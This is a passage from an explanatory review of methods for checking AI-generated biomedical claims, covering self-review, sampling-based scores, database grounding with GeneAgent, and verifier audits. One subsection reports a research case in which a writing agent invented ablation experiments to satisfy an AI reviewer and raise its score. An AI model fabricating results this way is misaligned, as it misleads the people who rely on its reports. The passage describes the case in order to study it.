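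The two results are compatible because noticing a planted error partway through a calculation is a different task from reconsidering a finished answer when asked. Both studies also deal mainly with reasoning problems, which contain what the model needs to find the error, for example by redoing a sum. A model can't work out how many mice an experiment used from the question alone.

### Verification questions answered afresh

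For factual claims, the draft itself gets in the way. A model that has just written "HRAS is a receptor tyrosine kinase" and still has the sentence in front of it tends to repeat it. Chain-of-Verification, which Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, keeps the draft out of sight during the check. It has four steps:

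1. The model writes a draft.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test the facts in it, such as "What kind of protein does HRAS encode?"
3. It answers these questions in new prompts that do not contain the draft.
4. It compares the answers with the draft and writes a corrected version.

In the "factored" variant, each question gets its own prompt, so one wrong answer can't influence the next. Open questions worked better than yes-or-no questions such as "Is HRAS a receptor tyrosine kinase?", because models tended to agree with whatever claim the question contained.

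Dhuliawala and colleagues tested the method on Llama 65B with 56 questions of the form "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?" Only about 17% of the names in the drafts were correct. When asked where one particular person was born, the model answered correctly about 70% of the time, so it often had the information to correct its own list. The best variant of the method raised the share of correct names to 36%.

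The revision removed correct names too. The average list went from 2.95 wrong names to 0.68, a net loss of 77%, and from 0.59 correct names to 0.38, a net loss of 36%. That trade is worthwhile on lists with this many errors. But if the method behaved the same way on a draft in which only 5% of the claims were false, about nine in ten of the claims it deleted would be true. It would probably do better on an easier draft, but the risk of losing true claims is a reason to have the model mark doubtful claims instead of deleting them.

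The results were better on short biographies, where the method included a separate prompt that compared each answer with the draft. An automated fact-checker scored the output. The share of supported facts rose from 56% to 71%, while the average number of facts per biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Unsupported facts roughly halved, from about seven to between three and four, and the number of supported facts hardly changed.

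Chain-of-Verification catches errors when the draft differs from the answer the model would give if asked directly. If the model has no information about a little-studied gene, it can get the verification question wrong too. Perplexity AI, which searches for documents, still did better than Chain-of-Verification on very rare facts. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also warns that the method may confirm wrong answers in engineering, where details are specialised and change often.

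### Agreement among repeated answers

A language model usually picks each next word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. The answers should agree if the model has learned the fact well and differ if it is guessing. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday.

SelfCheckGPT, by Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), turns this into a score. The model writes a passage and then 20 more in response to the same prompt. For each sentence in the first passage, a model is asked whether each of the other 20 supports it. "Yes" counts 0, "no" counts 1, and anything else counts 0.5. The sentence's score is the average, so a sentence with 15 "no" answers and 5 "yes" answers scores 0.75.

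Manakul and colleagues had people label 1,908 sentences from 238 biographical passages written by GPT-3, and 27% of the sentences were accurate. They measured how well SelfCheckGPT's scores separated false sentences from accurate ones using the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the precision of the flags over all levels of recall. SelfCheckGPT scored 93 on this measure, while a random ordering scores 73 because 73% of the sentences were false.

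A harder test excluded the passages that GPT-3 had invented entirely and measured how well the method found the seriously wrong sentences in the rest. Random ordering scored 30 and SelfCheckGPT scored 53. Manakul and colleagues then replaced the 20 passages sampled from the model with one real paragraph, the opening of the subject's Wikipedia article. The score rose to 65, and the method needed only one comparison per sentence instead of 20.

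### Semantic entropy

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that groups a model's answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. This is necessary because differently worded answers can mean the same thing, while a one-letter difference can change the meaning. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly names the G12C variant of the KRAS protein and sometimes incorrectly names G12D. A language model or a smaller specialised program puts two answers in the same group if it judges that each implies the other.

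The spread across groups is the semantic entropy. When the checker has only the answers and not the model's probabilities, the estimate uses counts, as *HalluScan* (2026) sets out:

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

Here *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, and the sum runs over all groups. As an illustration with invented counts, take ten answers to the question of what the protein STARD10 does:

| Meaning | Answers | *p* | −*p* ln *p* |
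|---|---|---|---|
| It transfers lipids | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| It regulates the cell's actin skeleton | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| It inhibits the mTOR pathway | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning, and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten had different meanings. A value of 0.90 indicates that the model is unsure, so a checker might send the claim to a database or a person. The entropy doesn't depend on which answer is true. STARD10 is a lipid transfer protein, but the entropy would still be 0.90 if six answers had said "actin skeleton" and three "transfers lipids".

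Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets, including the biomedical set BioASQ. On average, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time, compared with about 69% for entropy without the grouping by meaning and 50% for chance. The grouping can also make a correct answer look uncertain, as in one example where it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different meanings.

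To check a longer text, the method splits it into claims and has a model write questions that each claim would answer. The original model then answers each question three more times. The questions have to go into fresh prompts. If an agent wrongly concludes early in its run that HRAS is a receptor, and the checker resamples only the final summary with the earlier steps still in the prompt, every summary may repeat the error and the entropy will then be near zero.

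Entropy can also be near zero when the model has learned something false. Farquhar and colleagues limit their claims to confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They say the method does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception.

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found many wrong answers with low entropy in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On trivia questions, a substantial share of answers from Alibaba's Qwen3-4B had almost zero entropy, and these included both right and wrong answers, which no entropy cut-off can separate.

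This matters most to a user who needs a low error rate. Phillips and colleagues let a system withhold its most uncertain answers and measured the error rate among the rest. With Ministral 8B on BioASQ, entropy-based scores could not bring that rate down to 15% unless the system withheld nearly every answer. Adding a small classifier, which used the model's internal activity to estimate whether its answer would be correct, let the system reach a lower error rate. But the classifier had to be trained on answers already marked right or wrong, so the improvement depended on outside evidence. On the hardest set of medical questions, adding the classifier to semantic entropy did not reliably help the system meet its target error rates.

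### Asking another model

A second model might catch errors that the first one repeats, if the two don't make the same mistakes. In *MEDFABRIC*, Kwok, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested several models on fabricated medical statements. They had GPT-4o rewrite 646 correct answers to medical questions in its own style, then make a false version of each by adding one small factual error. In one pair, the true version links an abnormal reading to increased mortality in patients "with" head injuries, and the false version changes "with" to "without". Because GPT-4o wrote both versions, a detector can't rely on differences in style.

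The score, macro F1, averages performance on the true and the false answers. Giving every answer the same label scores 33, and tossing a coin scores about 50. Without evidence, GPT-4o scored 60 and Qwen3-4B scored 57. A small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 52, and a model with extra medical training scored only 34. Three annotators with biomedical training, who had a retrieved passage, scored 53 on a sample of the pairs.

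These scores probably understate how well models find ordinary errors, because Kwok and colleagues kept only fabrications that had already fooled a language model acting as a judge. The annotators also confirmed only 86% of a sample as genuine factual errors, so even a perfect detector would disagree with some of the labels. Still, the low scores show how hard it is for a model to detect a fluent, one-word medical error when it has nothing to compare it with. Providing the correct passage raised the score to as high as 91, while providing a deliberately wrong one lowered it to about 35, well below the score with no passage.

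Kwok and colleagues also had two models of different sizes, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B, pick the false answer in each pair. The choice often depended on which answer came first, so they presented each pair in both orders and counted it as solved only if the model was right both times. The models solved 38% and 41% of the pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. They tended to fail on the same pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.54 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement). These figures imply that both models failed on about half of the pairs, compared with about 37% if their failures had been independent.

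The larger model was therefore less useful as a second check than its own success rate suggests. Both models belong to the Qwen family, so the result does not show how often models from different developers share errors. Disagreement between two verifiers marks a claim for closer attention, but agreement between closely related models adds little evidence that the claim is correct.

The evidence is less clear on whether models are too lenient towards their own text. In a small comparison by Manakul and colleagues, GPT-3's scores for its own passages correlated with human judgements at 0.73, while ChatGPT's scores for the same passages correlated at 0.76. ChatGPT was the newer model, which may explain the gap. In the MedFabric test, GPT-4o did slightly better than the other models on fabrications it had written itself, but it had planted those errors on instruction. Models may be worse at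 spotting errors they make unknowingly.

### A reviewer's request that led to invented experiments

Review can also introduce false claims. The clearest case comes from *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025). The system it describes starts from a published machine-learning paper and its code, tries out changes until the results beat the original method, and uses the programming agent Claude Code to write a new paper about the improved method. The system then revises the draft in three rounds, which include comments from AI reviewers based on GPT-4o.

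The reviewer often commented on ablation studies, which are experiments that remove or change one part of a method to see how much it contributes. When it wrote that "validation through thorough ablation studies is insufficient", the writing agent often described ablation studies that had never been run, and the review score then went up. The reviewer had only the text of the paper, so it could not tell invented experiments from real ones. A person could tell only by checking the result files.

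Miyai and colleagues tried two countermeasures. They explicitly told the writing agent not to invent data or results if a reviewer asked for a new experiment or for an analysis that the available information did not allow. They also gave it a structured summary of the real results, with a detailed description of each setting and its outcome. The summary was particularly important, because even with the instruction, the agent tended to invent results unless it had enough real ones to report.

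Some fabrication remained even with both measures in place. Miyai and colleagues compared three finished papers with the code and result files and found that two of them reported auxiliary experiments that no one had run. These were in the ablation and analysis sections, where a reader is less likely to notice them than in the main results. They do not report how often fabrication occurred before and after the changes, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

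A high review score also did not indicate a more truthful paper. For one of the starting papers, the system produced several versions, and a separate AI reviewer scored them. Miyai and colleagues chose to release a version that scored 6. Two others scored 6.25 and 6.50 but, on inspection, contained more false numbers and claims.

### Choosing when to use self-review

Whether self-review is worthwhile depends on the kind of claim and on how the checker will use the result. One round of critique takes three model calls instead of one, while SelfCheckGPT needs 20 additional passages and 160 comparisons to check a passage of eight sentences. Even that may cost less than an expert's time, especially if the output is long and no suitable database exists. Fresh verification questions suit claims about well-studied genes, because the model probably has the right information even if the draft got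 it wrong. Repeated sampling is useful for deciding which claims to check first. The GeneAgent paper compares self-review with other verification strategies, including the database checks described in the next section.

It makes more sense to check a citation, a sample size or a result from the agent's own run against the original paper or file, which can show whether it is correct, than to ask the model again, because its second answer is only another guess or a repetition of the first.

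A clean self-review leaves an unknown number of errors behind, because the checker can't know in advance how many false claims the model would repeat every time. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, 50 of them false, suppose the model would repeat 20 of the false ones every time. Even if sampling caught the other 30 with no false alarms, 20 of the remaining 970 claims (2.1%) would still be false, and they would score as well as the true ones.

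If the agent revises its text after a review, the checker should keep the first draft and compare the two versions. Any experiment, number or reference that appears only in the revision needs a matching result file or source before anyone relies on it.

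## Checking claims against curated databases and retrieved papers

A model that has learned something false about a gene may repeat it however often it rereads its draft. Retrieval grounding means fetching database records or published papers and checking claims against them. Its main advantage is that these outside sources can reveal such errors. The result then depends on the sources as well as the model, and a source may be missing, wrong, out of date or irrelevant to the claim.

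### Naming gene sets without a database

Many experiments end with a list of genes that became active together, and the biologist wants to know what they have in common. The usual method is enrichment analysis, which compares the list with known gene sets to find those that overlap with it more than chance would explain. In *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*, Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2025) instead asked language models for a short name for the process the genes share, an essay supporting the name, and a confidence score from 0 to 1.

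Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 name 1,000 gene sets from the Gene Ontology and scored how similar in meaning its names were to the curators' names. In 60% of cases, GPT-4's name was closer to the curators' name than to at least 95% of all process names in the ontology. In another 13%, GPT-4 named a broader concept, such as "lipid metabolism and trafficking" for the negative regulation of triglyceride breakdown. GPT-4 also declined to name 87% of lists of random genes, while enrichment analysis found no significant term for 73% of such lists.

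Enrichment analysis works best on gene sets that resemble known ones, and these are often the least interesting because someone has already described them. So Hu and colleagues also tested 300 gene clusters from experiments. Enrichment analysis produced names for 229 clusters and GPT-4 for 135, but many of the names fit only a few of the genes. When they required an overlap of at least 20% between a cluster and the genes associated with its name, 21 of GPT-4's names and 4 from enrichment analysis remained.

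The supporting essays needed checking by hand. Four scientists reviewed 403 sentences about 20 of the clusters and found evidence in the literature for every stated fact in 354 (88%). Of the other 49 sentences, 34 speculated about a gene's function and 15 put a gene in the wrong category. In one of these, GPT-4 wrote that WDTC1 helps to regulate the cell cycle and cell death. The gene's protein is in fact a ubiquitin ligase, which tags other proteins, and has a role in fat cell formation.

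### How GeneAgent checks its draft

GeneAgent, the system from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), starts with the same prompt and automates the check. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the process has six steps:

1. GPT-4 writes a process name and several paragraphs about the genes.
2. GeneAgent turns the name into claims, using phrases such as "is involved in".
3. A component called selfVeri-Agent queries databases about the genes in each claim. It then writes a verification report with the evidence and a verdict of "supported", "partially supported" or "refuted".
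4. GeneAgent keeps or changes the name. If it changes the name, it also revises the paragraphs.
5. It extracts claims from the paragraphs and checks them in the same way, along with the name for a second time.
6. It uses the second report to write the final name and summary.

The selfVeri-Agent reaches 18 databases through four interfaces, which are programs that accept a query and return records.

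| Interface | Databases | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| g:Profiler | Gene Ontology, KEGG, Reactome, WikiPathways, Transfac, miRTarBase, CORUM, Human Phenotype Ontology | The five most enriched terms, with descriptions |
| Enrichr | KEGG (2021), Reactome (2022), BioPlanet (2019), MSigDB Hallmark (2020) | Five pathway names |
| E-utils | NCBI Gene, PubMed | Information about individual genes |
| AgentAPI (written for GeneAgent) | Four collections on diseases, protein domains, protein interactions and protein complexes | The ten most relevant entries |

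KEGG and Reactome, two collections of biological pathways, are included in both g:Profiler and Enrichr, so the 18 databases are not all independent sources. Matching results from the two interfaces may only mean that both returned the same record.

Wang and colleagues demonstrate the check with the claim that the six genes in the tumour example, from ERBB2 to KRAS, take part in receptor tyrosine kinase signalling. GeneAgent checks this claim in the first round because it comes from the process name. The selfVeri-Agent picks out the gene symbols and the process, then sends the symbols to an interface, usually Enrichr or g:Profiler for process names. Either one returns the pathways most strongly associated with the six genes. If receptor tyrosine kinase signalling is among them, the agent can label the claim "supported", and GeneAgent keeps the name.

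A pathway can rank high without containing all six genes. If the best match listed only five, the evidence would not support the claim about the sixth. The label "partially supported" fits such cases, but the agent gave it to only 1% of claims in the benchmark. The second round is more likely to catch an error about a single gene, such as "HRAS is a receptor tyrosine kinase". For claims in the paragraphs, GeneAgent relies mainly on E-utils and AgentAPI, which can return records about HRAS alone.

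### Hiding the answer from the checker

Wang and colleagues tested GeneAgent on gene sets whose correct names came from databases, including some that GeneAgent normally queries. A checker with access to the Gene Ontology could look up the name of a Gene Ontology set, so the researchers removed g:Profiler, with all eight of its databases, when they tested these sets. For gene sets from MSigDB, another collection, they removed the MSigDB Hallmark database from Enrichr.

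In one example, the Gene Ontology's name for a gene set is "regulation of protein oligomerization". Enrichment analysis with g:Profiler, which had access to the ontology, returned exactly that name, while GeneAgent without g:Profiler produced "protein sorting and lipid transport".

Masking makes the test more like work on an unfamiliar gene set, for which no database holds the exact answer. But related facts may remain in other databases, since KEGG and Reactome were still available through Enrichr. GPT-4 may also have learned some answers in training. Although its training data ended in September 2021 and the gene sets came from 2023 and 2024 releases, a new release of the Gene Ontology consists largely of older terms.

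### Results on 1,106 gene sets

The benchmark compares GeneAgent with GPT-4 given the same prompt but no database check. The scores measure how close each name is in meaning to the correct one, according to MedCPT, a language model for biomedical text. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

| Source of gene sets | Number of sets | GPT-4 alone | GeneAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene Ontology | 1,000 | 0.689 | 0.705 |
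| NeST (protein groups in human cancers) | 50 | 0.708 | 0.761 |
| MSigDB | 56 | 0.722 | 0.736 |

The overall gain is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.00003), but it is small: 0.016 on the Gene Ontology sets, about a tenth of the standard deviation of the scores. GeneAgent had a larger effect on the number of nearly exact names. Across all sets, names scoring above 0.9 rose from 104 to 170, and perfect matches from 3 to 15. Names scoring above 0.9 differ from the correct name only in minor ways, as "thiamine transport and metabolism" differs from "thiamine transport". A score between 0.7 and 0.9 usually means the name is too broad. Of the 402 Gene Ontology sets in this range, 303 had names closer to a broader term than to the correct one.

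The standard deviation of the scores on the Gene Ontology sets also rose, from 0.157 to 0.174, so checking may have made some names worse while improving others.

GeneAgent produced 15,903 claims about the 1,106 gene sets and obtained a verification report for all but the 0.4% that named no gene. It labelled 84% of the claims supported, 1% partially supported and 8% refuted. The reports for the other 7% contained no explicit decision. Wang and colleagues count the last three categories as "not supported". Such claims occurred in 794 gene sets, and GeneAgent modified its output for 703 of these (88.5%).

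GeneAgent changed its text for 703 gene sets, but some of the original statements may have been true and some of the replacements false. Wang and colleagues do not report how many changes replaced a false statement with a true one. If the whole gain in similarity came from these 703 sets, the similarity scores for their names rose by less than 0.03 on average. The score covers only the names, so it does not measure improvements to the paragraphs. The direct evidence on the verdicts is a human check of 132 of them, which found 92% correct.

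Most verdicts also rest on a single database query. GeneAgent made 19,273 queries for 15,848 claims, with at least one per claim, so at least 78% of the claims had only one. When that query went to an unsuitable database, the agent had no other result to compare it with.

### Comparing ways to verify

Wang and colleagues argue that a model reviewing its own work tends to be overconfident. They report that GeneAgent's database checks did better than other verification strategies in an experiment, and that GeneAgent also outperformed GPT-4 with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

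In a related comparison on the 56 MSigDB gene sets, GPT-4 had to list the biological processes associated with each set. A term counted as correct only if it exactly matched one that was significant in enrichment analysis.

| Information given to GPT-4 | Terms that matched | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gene names only | 195 of 348 | 56.0% |
| Gene descriptions from an ontology | 282 of 410 | 68.8% |
| GeneAgent's verification reports | 296 of 367 | 80.7% |

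Wang and colleagues treat the smaller share of unmatched terms as evidence of fewer hallucinations. But the test used g:Profiler to decide which terms were correct, and the masking rule for MSigDB sets left g:Profiler among GeneAgent's tools. The verification reports could therefore contain some of the terms that GPT-4 had to produce. The result shows that GPT-4 can repeat what a report contains, which is useful, but it probably overstates how much the reports reduce false statements in general.

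GeneAgent used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which is more than three years old. A newer model would probably make fewer errors in its first draft, so the 8% of claims refuted in 2025 can't be used to estimate its error rate. The databases would still have gaps, so a larger share of the refutations would then be false alarms.

Researchers have since turned to other designs. *Gene-R1* trains small language models for the same task, and *GPTBioInsightor*, a tool for identifying cell types, includes Hu and colleagues' prompts. *Agentic genomics* cites reviews that list dozens of agents across genomics and related fields. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* described agents working in parallel on data from millions of brain cells. No independent replication of GeneAgent's results appears to have been published.

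### Where database checks fail

Wang and colleagues examined cases in which GeneAgent's final name was far from the correct one. They attribute these failures mainly to GeneAgent rejecting a correct name because its databases did not cover the relevant facts, or accepting a wrong name because it had called a database that did not match the claim.

GeneAgent's labels make the first error more likely. An empty search result doesn't refute a claim, as the Gene Ontology's own rules make clear, but GeneAgent has no label for a claim that the evidence leaves open. Its selfVeri-Agent has to call such a claim supported, partially supported or refuted, or else give no decision. A wrong refutation can then lead GeneAgent to change a true sentence. NIH acknowledged the underlying limit when it announced the system, describing such models as "still limited by the information they can use" in a press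 release quoted in Nextgov's *NIH launches new AI agent for analyzing genomic data* (2025).

The second error arises because the databases group genes in different ways. For example, miRTarBase lists the genes that a given microRNA (a short RNA molecule) regulates. Genes with the same regulator may do different things, so a match in miRTarBase is weak evidence that they share a process.

Statistical ranking can also put an irrelevant term first, as in one of Hu and colleagues' examples. GPT-4 named a cluster of 16 proteins "regulation of cullin–RING ubiquitin ligase (CRL) complexes". CRL complexes are enzymes that mark other proteins for destruction. The most significant term from enrichment analysis was "negative regulation of pancreatic juice secretion". The ontology lists only five genes under that term, and three of them were in the cluster. "Protein ubiquitination", which is much closer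 to GPT-4's name, covered eight of the 16 proteins but was less significant. A verifier that relied on the top-ranked term would reject GPT-4's reasonable name.

Even a correct database label can be a poor standard. Wang and colleagues also tested GeneAgent on seven gene sets from mouse melanoma cells, using names from KEGG as the reference. KEGG's name for two of the sets was "Coronavirus disease 2019". GeneAgent described the genes in both as part of the ribosome, the structure that makes proteins, and its name covered 33 of 36 genes in one set and all 47 in the other. The ribosome is surely the more helpful answer for a biologist studying melanoma, but it would count as wrong in a strict comparison with the KEGG label.

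Another melanoma set shows the limit of checking one claim at a time. GeneAgent called the set "cytosolic ribosome", meaning ribosomes in the main body of the cell. The name covered only 13 of the 49 genes and left out genes for the separate ribosomes in mitochondria, the parts of the cell that produce most of its energy. A draft can contain only true claims and still mislead readers about the whole set. To find such omissions, the checker has to start from the input list and look for genes the text does not explain.

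### Wrong, old and missing entries

Curated databases contain mistakes too, and a wrong entry can be harder to notice than a missing one. Suppose an early paper assigned a gene to the wrong pathway, and a curator recorded the error. The language model may have learned the same error from that paper or from later articles that repeated it. If so, the draft can match the database, and the verifier will label a false claim "supported".

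Wang and colleagues did not measure how often the database entries were wrong, so their results don't show whether an error came from a wrong entry or from misreading the evidence. A checker can reduce the risk of relying on a wrong entry by looking at the evidence behind it. The Gene Ontology records the type of evidence for each annotation, and a direct experiment on the gene is usually stronger than an inference from a similar gene. GeneAgent's verdicts do not distinguish between these types of evidence. For an important claim, the checker should trace the entry back to the original paper.

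A database's age is easier to check. Three of the four Enrichr collections in GeneAgent date from 2021 or earlier, so they lack anything curators have added since then. The verification report should therefore give each database's name and version. Without these, readers can't tell whether a refuted claim was false or just too recent to be in the database.

These gaps affect new findings most. If the agent rewrites a correct but unlisted explanation to agree with the records, the text moves closer to what is already known. The benchmark would not show this loss, because it gives higher scores to names that resemble existing database terms.

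Wang and colleagues argue, by contrast, that a model reviewing its own output may miss new insights because it does not question its first answer enough. They point to details that GeneAgent added in the melanoma study. For one gene set, GeneAgent identified genes that contribute to particular parts of the respiratory chain, which cells use to produce energy, while GPT-4 named only the broader process. This shows that database records can make an explanation more specific, but the functions were already known.

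Hu and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 proposed a reasonable name that does not match the database. The Gene Ontology lists CCL19, CCL21 and CCR7 under "dendritic cell dendrite assembly", the growth of branches on a type of immune cell. GPT-4 named the process "lymphocyte homing and immune response regulation". The three genes are also critical to lymphocyte homing, the movement of certain immune cells to their target tissues.

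In such cases, the agent should keep the original claim, mark it as unverifiable and show which databases it searched. A person can then decide whether the claim is a possible discovery or a fabrication.

### Comparing claims with papers

Papers cover more topics than curated databases and usually report new findings earlier, but they are harder to check by computer because their evidence is in ordinary prose instead of fixed terms. Hu and colleagues used a separate GPT-4-based system to search for papers supporting the 403 sentences that their scientists had reviewed. It returned 489 citations. The title or abstract clearly supported the sentence in 383 cases and did not in the other 106 (22%). Some of those 106 papers may have contained support in the main text, which the reviewers did not examine systematically.

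*VerifAI* (Košprdić, Ljajić and colleagues, 2026) adds a trained verifier to this kind of search. For each biomedical question, the system retrieves ten abstracts from a collection of about 25.5 million in PubMed, the main index of medical papers. A language model writes an answer with a citation after each claim. The verifier then compares each claim with the abstract it cites and labels the pair "support", "contradict" or "no evidence".

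The verifier is an entailment model, so it classifies whether one text follows from another, not whether a claim is true in general. Košprdić and colleagues trained it on SciFact, a collection of expert-written scientific claims paired with abstracts, and tested it on 122 pairs kept out of the training data.

| Verifier | Correct labels | Contradictions found (of 27) |
|---|---|---|
| VerifAI's trained model | 89% | 21 |
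| GPT-4 | 81% | 16 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 80% | 22 |

GPT-4 Turbo found one more contradiction than the trained model but raised about 12 false alarms, compared with the trained model's 3. If a person has to investigate every flag, the trained model is clearly preferable. A much smaller model can therefore do better than a general one at a narrow task when it has suitable examples.

The comparison favours the trained model in two ways. It had learned from other examples in the same collection, while the GPT-4 models received only an instruction. Košprdić and colleagues also used these test results to help choose among several trained versions, which tends to inflate the chosen version's score.

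The verifier performed much worse on HealthVer, a collection of claims about COVID-19, each paired with a statement from a scientific paper. The version that VerifAI now uses labelled only 52% of the pairs in the test set correctly. It recognised 29% of the supported claims and 27% of the contradicted ones, and labelled most of the rest "no evidence". According to the abstract of the VerifAI paper, the system beat GPT-4 on HealthVer, but the paper's comparison with GPT-4 used SciFact. Laboratories should test such a verifier on claims from their own field before adopting it.

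The verifier's mistakes on SciFact show why contradictions are hard to detect. It accepted a claim that the mutations in metastases (tumours that have spread) are very similar to those in the original tumour, although the abstract described the tumours as evolving separately. Košprdić and colleagues suggest that the verifier relied on the many words the two texts shared. It also failed to reject a claim that the most common side effects of the drug semaglutide are cardiovascular. The abstract reported that they were gastrointestinal but did not explicitly contradict the cardiovascular claim, and the verifier returned "no evidence".

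VerifAI's search limits the quality of its answers before the verifier checks them. Košprdić and colleagues tested the whole system on 178 questions for which experts had chosen ten relevant abstracts each. For 42 of the questions, VerifAI retrieved none of the ten. When given the experts' abstracts, it reached the same conclusion as the experts 81% of the time, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo. With the abstracts it retrieved itself, it did so 71% of the time. For questions that required a list, the rate fell from 83% to 53%.

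The verifier, by contrast, scored higher with the retrieved abstracts, labelling up to 84% of the claims correctly, compared with 81% with the experts' selection. Accurate labels therefore don't guarantee a good answer, because the verifier checks each claim only against the cited abstract and doesn't account for papers that the search missed. The "correct" labels in this test also came from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, both of which had done worse than the verifier on SciFact. The 84% measures agreement with those models, and experts might have disagreed with all three.

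### Planted errors

Researchers can also test a grounding check by giving it statements they know to be unsupported. Süwer, Bagemihl and colleagues (2026) did this in *Conversational Multi-Agentic Network-Driven Disease Module Identification and Drug Repurposing Prediction With ChatDRex*, with an agent that looks for new uses of existing drugs. ChatDRex queries a knowledge graph (a database of links between genes, drugs and diseases), runs established analysis programs and searches the literature. A final check compares each answer with the results from these tools before the user sees it.

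The test used ten cases, each with an unsupported conclusion planted in the draft answer. One planted conclusion was that the cancer drug imatinib targets EGFR. The retrieved evidence supported only ABL1, KIT and PDGFRA as targets, so the system rejected the claim and revised the answer. Süwer and colleagues report that the system detected and corrected every planted error in most runs, across several language models.

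Ten cases can show that the mechanism works on errors of this kind, but they give only a rough idea of how often. A checker that catches 74% of such errors in the long run would still catch all ten about one time in 20, so a perfect score does not rule out recall that low. Rerunning the same ten cases shows whether the system is consistent, but it does not add new kinds of error. The researchers also wrote the cases for the test, and an agent's own mistakes may be less obvious than a drug with the wrong target.

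The test also doesn't measure how often ChatDRex rejects sound conclusions. All ten drafts contained an unsupported conclusion, so a checker that flagged every conclusion would have detected all ten. Measuring false alarms would require including sound conclusions in the test.

Other results from ChatDRex show that errors can enter before the final check. In a test with 174 plain-language questions, the best model got the correct answer from the knowledge graph about 76% of the time. If a query returns the wrong records, the final check compares the draft with those records and may approve a false claim.

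Errors can also enter when the agent explains a correct result. One of ChatDRex's tools, DIGEST, tests whether a group of genes has related functions, and the language model then describes the statistics. An automated judge accepted 30% of these descriptions. After human experts reviewed them, the figure rose to 66%. Süwer and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the judge and conclude that the underlying analysis is sound, but the experts still rejected about a third of the descriptions. A checker should compare the description with the tool's output before relying on it.

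## What happens when the automated checker is wrong

A verifier can flag a true claim or accept a false one. If a person reads every flag, a false alarm only wastes their time. But many systems have a model rewrite whatever the verifier rejects, so a false alarm can turn a correct sentence into a wrong one before anyone reads it. To measure how often this happens, people have to check the verifier's decisions by hand. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) did this in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* for a system that answers questions about heart disease.

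### An audit of 606 flags

The system covers four guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology (ESC), dated 2021 to 2025. Of the 160 test questions, 100 describe a patient and 60 ask for facts such as thresholds. The system works in five steps:

1. GPT-5.4 writes an answer of six or seven sentences without seeing the guidelines.
2. GPT-4.1-mini, a cheaper model, splits the answer into claims and sets aside those about the individual patient.
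3. A search finds the five guideline passages closest in meaning to each remaining claim.
4. GPT-4.1-mini labels the claim supported, refuted or unverifiable.
5. GPT-5.4 rewrites the answer to fix the refuted claims, and the system checks the new version. It allows up to three rewrites.

Masimov and colleagues withheld the guidelines from the first step so that errors would occur naturally. They compared four retrieval settings. The first divided the guidelines into 525 large pieces, and the second into 1,035 smaller ones, with most recommendations stored separately. The third limited the search to the relevant guideline, and the fourth to the relevant section of that guideline. Three runs of each setting produced 1,920 final answers.

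The verifier marked 606 claims in the first drafts as refuted, including repeats of the same claim across settings and runs. The researchers then checked every flagged claim against the guidelines.

| Result of the audit | Flags | Distinct claims |
|---|---|---|
| True hallucination: the claim contradicts the guideline | 284 | 59 |
| Verifier error: the claim agrees with the guideline | 235 | 75 |
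| The claim is correct according to another source, and the guideline does not contradict it | 50 | 18 |
| The claim follows another version of the guideline | 37 | 8 |
| Total | 606 | 160 |

The verifier's precision, the share of its flags that were true hallucinations, was 47%. It ranged from 44.7% with the large pieces to 50.6% with the section filter. Counting each distinct claim once lowers the precision to 37%, because the verifier flagged each true hallucination more times, on average, than each correct claim.

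The precision also depends on what the user needs. A doctor who wants the current recommendation would want a warning about a claim from an older guideline. Counting the 37 flags on such claims as correct raises the precision to 53%. The 50 claims that another source supports should have been labeled "unverifiable".

As in the earlier example with 1,000 claims, the verifier had low precision even though it rarely flagged true claims. It accepted 14,274 claims, most of them true, so the 322 flags on claims that were not hallucinations amount to a false-alarm rate of only about 2%.

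The false claims were also hard to tell from true ones. Of the 59 distinct hallucinations, 25 had a wrong number and 14 had the wrong strength or logic, such as "is recommended" where the guideline has "should be considered". Only 6 attributed content to a part of the guideline that does not contain it. The verifier had to judge from five short passages whether the evidence concerned the same patients as the claim and whether a difference in wording changed the meaning.

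### How a false alarm becomes an error

The rewriting model receives each claim the verifier marked as refuted, along with the verifier's one-sentence reason. It is instructed to fix that problem and keep everything else. If the claim was right, the model has to fix a problem that doesn't exist.

Suppose a draft correctly defines an atrial high-rate episode, a burst of fast beats in the heart's upper chambers, as at least 170 beats per minute. The verifier misreads a passage about another threshold and marks the claim as refuted. The rewriting model may then insert the wrong number, switch to "a fast rate", which is true but less useful, or keep the correct number and fail the next check. This example is invented, but Masimov and colleagues found all three outcomes among the 75 correct claims that the verifier had wrongly refuted.

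| Outcome after rewriting | 59 true hallucinations | 75 verifier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Final claim correct | 38 | 18 |
| Claim weakened | 8 | 17 |
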